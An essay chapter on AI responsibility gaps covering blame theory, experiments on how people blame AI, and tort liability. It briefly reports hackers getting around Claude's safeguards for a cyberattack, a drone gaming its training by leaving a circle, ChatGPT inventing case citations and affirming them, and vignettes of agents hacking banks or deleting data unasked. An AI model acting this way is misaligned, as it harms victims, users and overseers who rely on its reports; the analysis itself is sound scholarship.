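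Not knowing who is to blame is different from nobody being to blame. The chapter compares not knowing to stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it deserves a telling-off but is long gone. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also make culprits harder to find. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an agent's actions may depend on its developer's instructions, its user's request, messages from other agents and whatever it comes across while working. The user may also be anonymous. Good records would help to identify a culprit in such cases, but where everyone behaved reasonably, there is no culprit to find.

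### Whether companies can deserve blame

Pettit proposes blaming the company itself when the individuals' faults seem too small. He supports this with a puzzle about committees. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a driving system, and company rules allow it only if the system is well tested, secure and legal. Ana doubts the testing, Ben the security and Chloe the legal advice, but each is satisfied on the other two points. If they vote on each point separately, all three pass two to one. The company then releases the system, although each manager, deciding alone, would have held it back.

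Each manager can point to a consistent voting record and deny responsibility for the release. Pettit thinks holding companies responsible is the only way to prevent such gaps. One could reply that Ana, Ben and Chloe saw the result before the release and could have objected, so they may deserve blame for going along with it. But companies can also fail in ways that no employee notices. If one office receives complaints about sudden braking, another holds the sensor data that would explain them, and nobody has arranged for the two to share information, the company has been careless even if every clerk has done a good job.

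Danaher doubts that blaming companies will satisfy people. He recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just the banks to be fined. A company might still deserve blame, whether or not blaming it satisfies the public. The doubt is stronger about punishment, because a company cannot feel pain and a fine may cost its customers and junior staff more than its directors. But a company can admit a fault, apologise and change how it works, which is much of what people want from someone they blame.

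The premise that organisations are never fit targets of blame is weak. According to Da Silva, Christian List takes a middle position. List would treat AI systems somewhat like companies, and if a system cannot meet the conditions for responsibility, he would require someone to accept strict liability for it as a second-best solution. Matthias now focuses mainly on companies. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

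### Whether machines can deserve blame

Sparrow excluded machines because he held that punishment requires suffering. He added that if people ever built a robot that could suffer in a morally serious way, there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

Cogley disagrees. He imagines a future military robot that can tell right from wrong within its own field of work and has "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and changes how the robot behaves afterwards. When we blame someone, we express the judgement that an act was wrong and invite the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Since this robot could do wrong and acknowledge it, Cogley thinks it could deserve blame without feeling anything. He concedes that disabling a robot that cannot be harmed is not strictly punishment, so he calls it "punishment*". He thinks punishment* could still serve most of the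 purposes that make human punishment worthwhile, such as teaching the offender and expressing condemnation. He answers the objection that the robot wouldn't be in pain by arguing that the wish to cause pain is not a good reason for punishing anyone.

This is a good reply to people who justify punishment by its effects. It is less persuasive to people who believe in basic desert, because they think a wrongdoer deserves something unpleasant, and nothing is unpleasant for this robot.

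Today's systems fall short of Cogley's robot. A chatbot will readily apologise when a user corrects it, but the correction usually doesn't change the underlying model, so the next user may get the same wrong answer. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that language models trained on human feedback have a deeper problem. This training reduces all values, from accuracy to politeness, to a single score and adjusts the model to raise it. According to Sarma, a moral agent must be able to treat some acts as forbidden whatever the score, and to stop when it is about to do them. Sarma concludes that such models are instruments, however sophisticated. The inference from training to behaviour is open to question, since a system trained to raise a score might learn to treat certain acts as forbidden. But few people argue that current models deserve blame, so the premise about machines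 looks safe for now.

Danaher notes that people blame robots more readily when the robots look human, which gives manufacturers an incentive to build humanlike robots to deflect blame that they themselves deserve.

### Whether a gap is a bad thing

Two patients need a hospital's last ventilator, and whichever one the doctor chooses, the other will die. In a 2022 paper that Da Silva summarizes, Danaher argues that it can be better to leave such tragic choices to a machine, even if nobody is then responsible for the outcome, because the machine feels no anguish and the doctor does not have to live with the decision. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that there is some reason to welcome such gaps in responsibility even when the choice isn't tragic, because being responsible for wrongdoing is itself bad for a person.

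The Cambridge chapter gives reasons to doubt that a gap would do much damage. If blame is meant to prevent the next accident, a programmer may achieve that by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. If blame is meant to affirm the value of the person who died, there are other ways to do that, such as a funeral. Tigard similarly suggests that giving people reasons can meet some of the needs that seem to call for blame. But Da Silva points out that an explanation may not be enough for a bereaved family who also want redress.

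These arguments are most convincing when no one deserves blame. The hospital's machine may spare the doctor an impossible choice, but it does not excuse a manager who ignored warnings that the hospital needed more ventilators.

### Where someone does deserve blame

Danaher's own standard for punishment is that a person intended the harm, was reckless about it or was grossly negligent. None of these requires anyone to predict exactly what a machine will do. (Ordinary carelessness falls below his standard, but an engineer who makes a careless mistake may still deserve criticism without deserving prison.)

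Intentional misuse is the simplest case. Krook describes a cyberattack that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in November 2025. Chinese hackers got around Claude's safeguards and used it against thirty targets around the world, succeeding in a few cases. Claude did most of the work on its own, but that does not excuse the hackers, who set out to break into those organisations.

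People also deserve blame when they know about a danger and disregard it. Krook suggests looking at a developer's internal tests, which may show that it knew its product could help users commit crimes. A developer who did nothing about such results might escape a criminal conviction, because courts are often reluctant to convict people for failing to act, but the moral case is clearer. A manager who reads that her company's cars fail to recognise wheelchairs at dusk, and releases them anyway to beat a competitor, deserves blame for the people they hit.

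Someone who deletes that test report after a crash deserves blame for hiding the evidence, even if the crash was nobody's fault. If the cars stay on the road because investigators never see the report, that person shares the blame for later crashes too.

Deceiving users is blameworthy even on the accounts that started the debate. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising their dangers. Sparrow let programmers pass responsibility to the army only if they had been open about what could go wrong. A company that hides the risks of its system cannot claim that its customers accepted them.

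Users can also be at fault. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Sarma discusses, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had asked the chatbot whether the decisions were real, and it had answered yes. Sarma argues that they treated an instrument as if it were a witness. This explanation does not excuse the mistake, because lawyers have a duty to check the cases they cite. They could not have predicted which decisions ChatGPT would invent, but they could have looked up each decision before citing it.

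## How people assign blame for AI failures in experiments

Jurors, customers and newspaper readers judge for themselves who is to blame for an AI incident, whatever philosophers conclude. Danaher's retribution gap depends on how they do this, because he assumes that people will want to punish someone even when nobody is guilty. Psychologists have studied these judgments by giving people short stories about AI failures and asking how much blame each party deserves. Most people consider control, knowledge and wrongdoing. But many also blame the machine, which cannot deserve blame if it is not a moral agent, and involving a machine changes how much people blame the humans around it.

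### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI played a part in an unintended harm, such as a leaked manuscript or the loss of business files. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Then they divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

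The jurors were fairly good at ranking people as the desert theory recommends. When two parties had both helped cause the harm, jurors gave at least as much fault to the one with more duty or ability to prevent it in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. They were much less consistent about how much fault to assign. They gave two parties with the same answers to every question shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

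Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted important data without asking anyone. Assigning fault to the AI correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with jurors' views on whether AI can plan or feel.

Three jurors who gave the same answer in the first round reassigned the AI's share of the fault differently in the second. All three had started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user, almost the same proportions between them as before. The third chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. This more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, although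 the only new information was that software cannot be at fault in law.

Of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its fault to the user or the victim instead of moving all of it to the company. When the comparison is with the original proportions, 26 of 95 judgements (27%) gave the user or the victim extra fault, and the victim received extra fault in 13 of those 26. The 27% figure is better evidence that people change their minds about who is at fault, because a juror who keeps the original proportions has not changed their mind about anyone.

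In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors how their percentages would affect the victim's compensation. Under one rule, a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Jurors who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold moved the victim's share across it in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only of rules without one. One of them cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare, so most jurors do not seem to have chosen their percentages to get a particular payout.

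### An AI agent that hacks bank accounts

Control and knowledge also mattered in five studies reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Each study had between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI agent to make money, and the agent does so by hacking bank accounts. In other versions, the user orders the hacking, or the human and the AI swap roles. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

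| Who gave the instruction | The instruction | Who did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Make money by hacking banks | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human | Make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Make money by hacking banks | Human | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Make money | Human | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the user who ordered a crime far more than the one who only asked for money, as the desert theory says they should. They also made some allowance for the AI, which scored 74 for blame when it chose to hack banks, while a human who made the same choice scored 94. But 74 is very high for something that is not a moral agent, and 50 is a lot for a user who gave a harmless instruction. Perhaps some participants thought it was careless to give an AI agent that task at all.

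Carro and Lagnado retold the story of the harmless instruction with the AI split into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. This drop is hard to reconcile with desert, because the user did exactly the same thing in both versions. If the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, a company could make its staff look less guilty just by describing its system in more detail.

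Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the story. Participants judged a developer who found the danger in testing and released the system anyway about as harshly as one who never ran the tests. On the usual scale of culpability, the first developer is worse because they knew of the danger. The comparison is confounded, though, because only the story with the developer who knew also included a user who ordered the hacking.

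### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails even though he or she could barely control what happened. This shields the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The safety driver in a self-driving test car, like the one in Uber's fatal crash in 2018, is an obvious candidate.

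Awad et al. (2020) tested how people assign blame using stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants used 100-point scales to rate the blame and causal responsibility of the human, and of either the car or the company that made it. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was human or not. When the main driver failed to swerve and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants.

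In the best of the five studies, which presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the human's blame score was less than 3 points higher than the machine's. People still blamed the human more, but the much larger gap in the early studies may be a poor guide to how the general public assigns blame. Carro and Lagnado also cite two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human.

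The experiment supports only half of Elish's idea. People blamed the machine less when a human shared the blame. Blame averaged 76 for a fully automated car and 60 for a car that made the same mistake with a human backup. But the human in these stories could have prevented the death and didn't, so they deserved some blame. A full test would vary only how much the human could have done, for example by changing how many seconds the backup driver had to react.

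The jurors who shifted an AI's fault to the user or the victim come closer to what Elish describes, because the user and the victim had done nothing beyond what the jurors already knew about. The bank-hacking stories show the opposite pattern, since the user with less control over the crime got less blame and the AI got more.

### When a machine shields people from blame

The people behind a machine may get less blame than they deserve if others blame the machine instead, or if its involvement makes a wrong look less like anyone's fault. The best-known evidence comes from Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies, mostly about hiring that discriminated against women, with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States. People felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than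 when a person did. Even Norwegian technology workers who said they knew a lot about AI showed this difference.

Bigman and colleagues' explanation is that people don't think machines have prejudiced motives. If that is right, some of the difference may be deserved, because a manager who turns women away out of contempt has a worse state of mind than one who failed to check the software. But participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. That is harder to defend, since the women lost the same jobs either way.

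The explanation is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies of harmful decisions by AI systems, with 1,153 participants in total. Participants still put a lot of blame on the systems' designers and users. They blamed designers and users more when the system gave a plainly discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the affected person's race or gender, but they did not blame the machine more. An explanation alone did not change how much they blamed the humans or the machine. Blame for the machine depended most on whether participants thought a machine could be a suitable target.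 Those who thought so blamed it about as much as the humans, and the others chose not to blame it.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports a stranger kind of shielding in an experiment with 513 American participants. In the scenario, Jarvis, who is either a farm employee, a company or a robot, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis knows about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill, or a dry season makes many people sick. Participants rated blame from 1 to 7.

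Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame in all three versions. But the robot got less blame when people fell ill than when they didn't. This is the reverse of ordinary moral luck, where a careless driver gets more blame if a child dies. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster people look for a human who is "really" responsible instead of the robot. That would ease the worry that machines will become scapegoats, but the statistical evidence is weak. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

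### What a rating for a machine means

People who rate a robot's blame at five out of seven might mean that the robot deserves to suffer, that its makers do, or only that it caused the harm, as one might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Awad and colleagues raise all three possibilities but don't decide between them. Stuart and Kneer tried to rule out loose talk about the robot's mind by letting participants say that it merely "had information" about the pollution, but participants were just as willing to say that it knew.

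*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) suggests that many people do not have a settled view of AI's responsibility. In two experiments with 200 participants each, people read about real defendants in Florida and a decision or advice about their bail. They rated an AI program and a human about equally on blame and on whether each should compensate those harmed, although a program has no money. They thought the human had a greater duty to protect the defendant's rights, but they expected both to justify what they had done.

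Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. The pilot was human in half the stories and an AI in the other half. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both cases, and Kneer and Christen found considerable willingness to hold the AI morally responsible, which Sparrow had expected people to resist. The experiment is less informative about the retribution gap, because Kneer and Christen asked participants how responsible the pilot and the commanding general were, but not whether anyone should be punished.

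### Onlookers and victims

Everyone in these experiments was an onlooker. Awad and colleagues defend the use of imagined cases by arguing that they mislead mainly about what people would do themselves, and less about how they judge others. That defence doesn't extend to people who have been personally affected. The experiments don't show whether a woman whose husband was killed by a self-driving car would be angrier than any participant, or would care less about punishment than about learning what happened.

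The stories also give participants facts that real victims have to fight for. A participant reads that Jarvis knew about the pollution. After a real incident, the two sides may dispute what the company knew, and the victim may first hear about it from a lawyer or an angry newspaper column. A participant who rates a programmer's blame at 70 out of 100 also doesn't have to meet her, hear her apology or decide whether she should lose her job.

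### Whether the wish to punish deserves any weight

Kraaijeveld, one of the philosophers whom Kneer and Christen discuss, argues that even if real victims want someone to suffer when nobody is guilty, this is no reason to punish anyone. The argument relies on the philosopher Wiegman's evolutionary account of anger, which holds that anger at wrongdoers spread among our ancestors because punishment had useful effects, such as deterring people from doing wrong again. Anger would have spread whether or not wrongdoers deserved to suffer, so the feeling that they deserve it is not evidence that punishment has any value apart from its effects.

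Kraaijeveld concludes that when a robot causes harm and no one is to blame, people should not act on their desire for retribution and should train themselves out of it. After the fatal Uber crash, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Nobody can be sure of the attackers' motives, but if they wanted retribution, they targeted the wrong company. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with the death.

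If the evolutionary argument works, it also undermines the feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt it. The argument is also hardly necessary here, because people who believe in desert already think it is wrong to punish the innocent and can condemn the attacks in Arizona on that basis.

The evolutionary argument also doesn't make people less angry. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the wider debate about responsibility gaps to disagreement over how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, should count. One reason for institutions to take these attitudes seriously is Danaher's worry that people will lose trust in the law. A better reason is that victims usually want several things at once, and the evolutionary argument applies only to the desire for punishment. Da Silva points out that a responsibility gap can also make it hard to get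 compensation, an apology or an explanation. A family can reasonably demand these from a company or a court without wanting anyone to suffer, and a theory about the origins of anger doesn't give the court a reason to refuse.

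## Liability as a duty to pay

A bereaved family that wants compensation has to find a person or company that is liable for the death, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Most liability rules come from tort law, the part of civil law that deals with the injuries and losses people cause one another, with or without a contract between them.

### Paying without deserving blame

Under the negligence rule, people who cause harm must pay only if they took less care than the courts require, whereas under strict liability they must pay however careful they were. In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Shavell (2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule and says courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

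Negligence is often a moral fault, but it does not have to be. Judges compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, and mostly ignore whether this particular person could have done better. A learner driver who concentrates as hard as she can and still hits a parked car is liable, because a competent driver would have avoided it. English courts are even likely to order compensation from a man who attacks someone during a schizophrenic episode, believing that he is defending himself, though hardly anyone would say that he deserves blame.

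Shavell gives practical reasons for holding everyone to one standard. A court can't easily tell how hard it is for a particular person to be careful. It also sees only the moment when a driver swerved, not his general habits of attention, and even an attentive driver may swerve when he sneezes. A uniform standard also keeps some of the clumsiest drivers off the road, because it would be too hard for them to meet.

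Under vicarious liability, employers must pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. This gives victims someone with money to claim from, and gives employers a reason to control the risks their staff create.

Strict liability is even further from desert, since a demolition firm that follows every safety rule must still pay for the neighbours' broken windows. Danaher suggests that lawmakers could also borrow from the rules for people who keep animals. American courts usually limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, but Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should not require uncommonness. That requirement could exempt self-driving cars once they became common, even though there would then be enough of them to injure many people.

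People can also deserve blame without owing anything. If two drivers are equally negligent, only the one who injures someone is liable, as Zipursky points out in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*. A surgeon who botches an operation doesn't have to pay for the patient's death if the patient would have died anyway.

### Defective products

Someone injured by a product can often claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, but usually has to prove that the product was defective. American courts recognise three kinds of defect.

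A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, as when one car in 10,000 leaves the factory with a loose sensor. The maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent. Software rarely has defects of this kind, because every copy is the same, though a corrupted update might count. A design defect affects every unit, as when all cars of one model fail to recognise wheelchairs at dusk. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. Tumour-detection software probably has a warning defect if the company selling it doesn't tell hospitals that it works badly on old scanners.

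One of the two main tests courts use for defective design is the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A car that accelerates into a wall on a clear day plainly fails. The test is harder to apply to a car whose software sometimes mistakes a child for a plastic bag, because most drivers have no definite expectation of how often that should happen, and those who do may have got it from an advertisement.

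Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by asking whether a feasible alternative would have prevented the injury at a reasonable cost. This test suits complicated products better, but it is expensive for victims. For a neural network, the alternative might be different training data or an extra check on its outputs, and a victim may need the company's test results and an expert witness to show that either would have worked.

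The risk-utility test also reintroduces much of the negligence rule. Although the court judges the design rather than the designer's conduct, a careful designer would usually have changed a design that fails the test. The term "strict liability", which lawyers often apply to product liability as a whole, therefore fits manufacturing defects much better than design defects.

### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much safety is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947) in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a dispute over a barge full of flour.

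On 4 January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when the lines holding a barge called the *Anna C* gave way. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The tug's side was at fault for the lines, which left the question of whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

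Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. He didn't put any numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded and busy with war traffic, so it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. (This was also a kind of vicarious liability, since it was the attendant who had left the barge.)

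To see how the formula might apply to software, suppose a company's delivery robots make a million trips a year on city pavements. One trip in 20,000 injures a pedestrian, and the average injury costs the victim $40,000. A software safeguard that slows the robots near people would cut the risk to one trip in 100,000, but the slower deliveries would cost $600,000 a year. The company could also pay people to watch every trip remotely, which would prevent the remaining injuries but cost another $3 million.

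| Safeguards | Yearly cost of safeguards | Expected injuries | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Slowing near people | $600,000 | 10 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Slowing and remote watchers | $3,600,000 | 0 | $0 | $3,600,000 |

Slowing the robots costs $600,000 and prevents $1.6 million of harm, so a company that doesn't do it is careless. For each trip, slowing them costs 60 cents and reduces P by 0.00004, which, multiplied by an L of $40,000, is worth $1.60. The formula doesn't require the company to pay watchers $3 million to prevent the last $400,000 of harm.

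The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of P, which may be little more than a guess for a new AI system. Ten injured pedestrians a year also receive no compensation, because the company took all the care that the formula requires.

### Strict liability and the number of robots

Under strict liability, this company would have to pay the total in the last column, so it would slow the robots and do without watchers. It would make the same choice under negligence, since it would owe $2 million in damages if it did nothing and could avoid all damages by spending $600,000. Shavell writes the total cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Either rule leads to the x with the lowest total, provided that courts set the standard of care correctly.

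Strict liability discourages the activity itself more than negligence does, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose each delivery costs the company $3, including the safeguard, and a customer will pay $3.20 to have a sandwich delivered. The trip also exposes pedestrians to 40 cents of expected harm, so its total cost is $3.40 and it is not worth making. Under negligence, the company doesn't pay for that harm because it took the safeguard, so it makes the trip and earns 20 cents. Under strict liability, it would have to charge at least $3.40, which is more than the customer will pay, so the delivery isn't made.

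A court could in theory call the trip itself negligent, but judges rarely ask whether a journey was worth making. They would find it hard to work out how many deliveries a city ought to have. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company, along with other decisions that a court can't easily inspect. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror, and how thoroughly a developer tests a system may be another.

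The argument for strict liability is strongest when the victims are strangers, because customers who understand a risk take it into account before they buy. Diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning eat out less, even if the restaurants aren't liable. If diners underestimate the risk, they eat out too much, and strict liability corrects this by adding the cost of the illnesses to the price of the meal. Users of a new AI product are likely to misjudge its risks, which is a reason to protect them as well as bystanders.

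Strict liability has a corresponding weakness, because victims who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid danger. Shavell proved that no rule based only on each side's level of care can lead both sides to the right level of activity. This hardly matters for pavement robots, since few people would walk more because they expected compensation for an injury.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested the simpler approach of putting the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the Air Canada case, the airline was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, because it could have checked its chatbot against its fares policy once, while thousands of customers would each have had to check for themselves. But as Shavell notes, this approach assumes that one party's precautions alone would be enough. The developer of a hospital's tumour-detection software may need to test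 it on many kinds of scan, and the hospital may also need to test it on its own machines.

### Moral reasons to pay

These economic arguments would work just as well if the company paid its $400,000 to the government, so they don't fully explain why the money should go to the victims. Corrective justice explains this with the principle that someone who wrongfully causes a loss owes compensation to the person who suffered it. The principle fits negligence well, but it is harder to apply to strict liability, because the careful robot company doesn't seem to have wronged the ten pedestrians. Some theorists reply that the wrong is injuring people and then not compensating them.

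In *Responsibility and Fault*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (2002) argues instead that people are responsible for outcomes simply because they intervened in the world. He holds that acting means taking on certain risks, so responsibility can be a matter of luck. He calls this "outcome responsibility" and treats blame and legal liability as further questions.

The step from there to strict liability relies on the idea that whoever gains from a risky activity should, in fairness, also bear its losses. The robot company keeps the profit from a million trips, so it should cover the losses from the ten that went wrong rather than leave them to people who weren't its customers. Covering those losses through higher prices would add 40 cents to each trip, while leaving them uncovered would cost ten pedestrians $40,000 each.

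The pedestrians also intervened in the world by going for a walk, but walking doesn't put the company at any comparable risk. They may also enjoy cheap deliveries on other days, but people who use the robots often would pay more through the price. The argument from gains is weaker when the operator gains nothing. If a volunteer gives away an app that describes street scenes to blind people, the users get nearly all the benefit, and a public compensation fund seems fairer than bankrupting the volunteer.

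Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends a kind of responsibility that need not make someone deserve blame. Adams focuses more on how people should act given their connection to an outcome than on how others should treat them. On this view, the robot company's managers can believe they were right to release the robots and still see the injuries as theirs to deal with.

### Whether it is fair to charge the faultless

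A dissertation on product liability, *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), extends Hart's criticism of strict criminal liability to tort law. On this argument, the law fails to respect people as beings who make choices if they can't predict whether they will be liable.

This is a serious objection to surprising an individual with a ruinous bill. It has less force when the bill goes to a company that can predict about ten injuries a year, set money aside for them, and stop running robots if the cost is too high. Paying is also not a punishment. If the company doesn't pay, the loss stays with a pedestrian who is just as faultless and had no say.

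### What money leaves undone

A family may feel that compensation alone doesn't condemn what happened to them. Courts sometimes also use money to express disapproval, by awarding punitive damages or making wrongdoers give up their profits (Lemley and Casey, 2019, *Remedies for Robots*). The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), for instance, awarded punitive damages as well as compensation. These remedies are suitable only when someone behaved badly, and a robot's designers and owners often didn't. Lemley and Casey suggest that the law may need to focus less on moral guilt and more on compensating victims without proof of fault.

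Extra damages can also make a company pay for all the harm it causes, a purpose unrelated to condemnation. If only one victim in four can trace an injury to the robot company, ordinary damages would cover only a quarter of the harm it does. Shavell's reasoning implies that the company should pay each victim who can trace the injury four times the harm, or $160,000.

Compensation doesn't stop the robots from hurting the next person, either. A court can order a company to change its conduct, but Lemley and Casey stress how hard it can be to turn such an order into code. They describe engineers who trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in, so the drone learned to leave the circle to get closer to the centre quickly. An order to keep robots away from pedestrians might lead to an equally unwelcome solution. Some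 systems may need to be shut down permanently, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty".

### Insurance, insolvency and lawsuits that never happen

When an insurer pays the damages, Shavell argues, a company's reason to be careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check whether the company's robots slow down near people might charge $400,000 a year if they do and $2 million if they don't, so the company would still install the safeguard. An insurer that can't check will tend to cover only part of the loss, so that the company still has a financial reason to be careful.

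A company that can't pay is a bigger problem. A start-up with $1 million in assets might sell a product that has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so a safeguard that would remove the risk for $100,000 is well worth buying. But the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20,000, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, and making a richer business liable if it has some control over the poorer one.

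Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and litigants' time for every dollar that victims receive. In one of his examples, an accident that causes $100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which would reduce the risk to 1%. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues and the injurer never spends the dollar. Many chatbot errors probably do too little harm individually for anyone to sue, but a lot of harm in total. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) treats inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit as reasons to regulate safety in advance.

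### Long supply chains

A victim may know that an AI system caused the injury but not which company's part of it failed. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that the fault lay in the model, 35% in the sensors and 25% in the operator's settings. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, so none of the companies would pay. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, which would make the companies pay 40%, 35% and 25% of the loss. Shavell shows that this can preserve their incentives to take care if the court gets the probabilities right.

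A simpler solution is to let the victim claim full compensation from the company that ran the system. That company can then recover money from its suppliers, because it chose them and can see their contracts. Lawmakers can also bar certain defenses. California's AB 316, for example, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Whether strict rules slow useful products

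Strict liability can put a safer product at a disadvantage if its more dangerous competitor is liable only for negligence. In the earlier example, a company's self-driving cars killed three people in 30 million trips, and human drivers would have killed nine on the same trips. If courts value each death at $10 million, a strictly liable company pays $30 million, or $1 a trip. If human drivers are liable only for negligence, and victims' families can prove it for two of the nine deaths, the drivers' insurers pay $20 million, or about 67 cents a trip.

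This is a good objection to applying strict liability only to self-driving cars. If human drivers were strictly liable too, the nine deaths they cause would cost them $90 million, or $3 a trip, and self-driving cars would have the advantage they should have.

Negligence liability can also slow useful products. Shavell shows that when courts make mistakes about how careful someone was, people tend to take more precautions than are worthwhile, to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A developer who doesn't know what a court will count as reasonable testing may delay a product longer than one who expects to pay for any injuries the product causes.

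### Insurers' AI exclusions

Many American businesses rely on commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure other people or damage other people's property. These policies traditionally didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most insurers use for these policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

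Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms from Verisk, the office's parent company. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for that category. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy on a company's products and finished work.

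Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes a chatbot, but it might also include a delivery robot. An insurer could argue that braking for a pedestrian is a response, and the insured company could answer that the definition is about output such as text and images. In October 2026 the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

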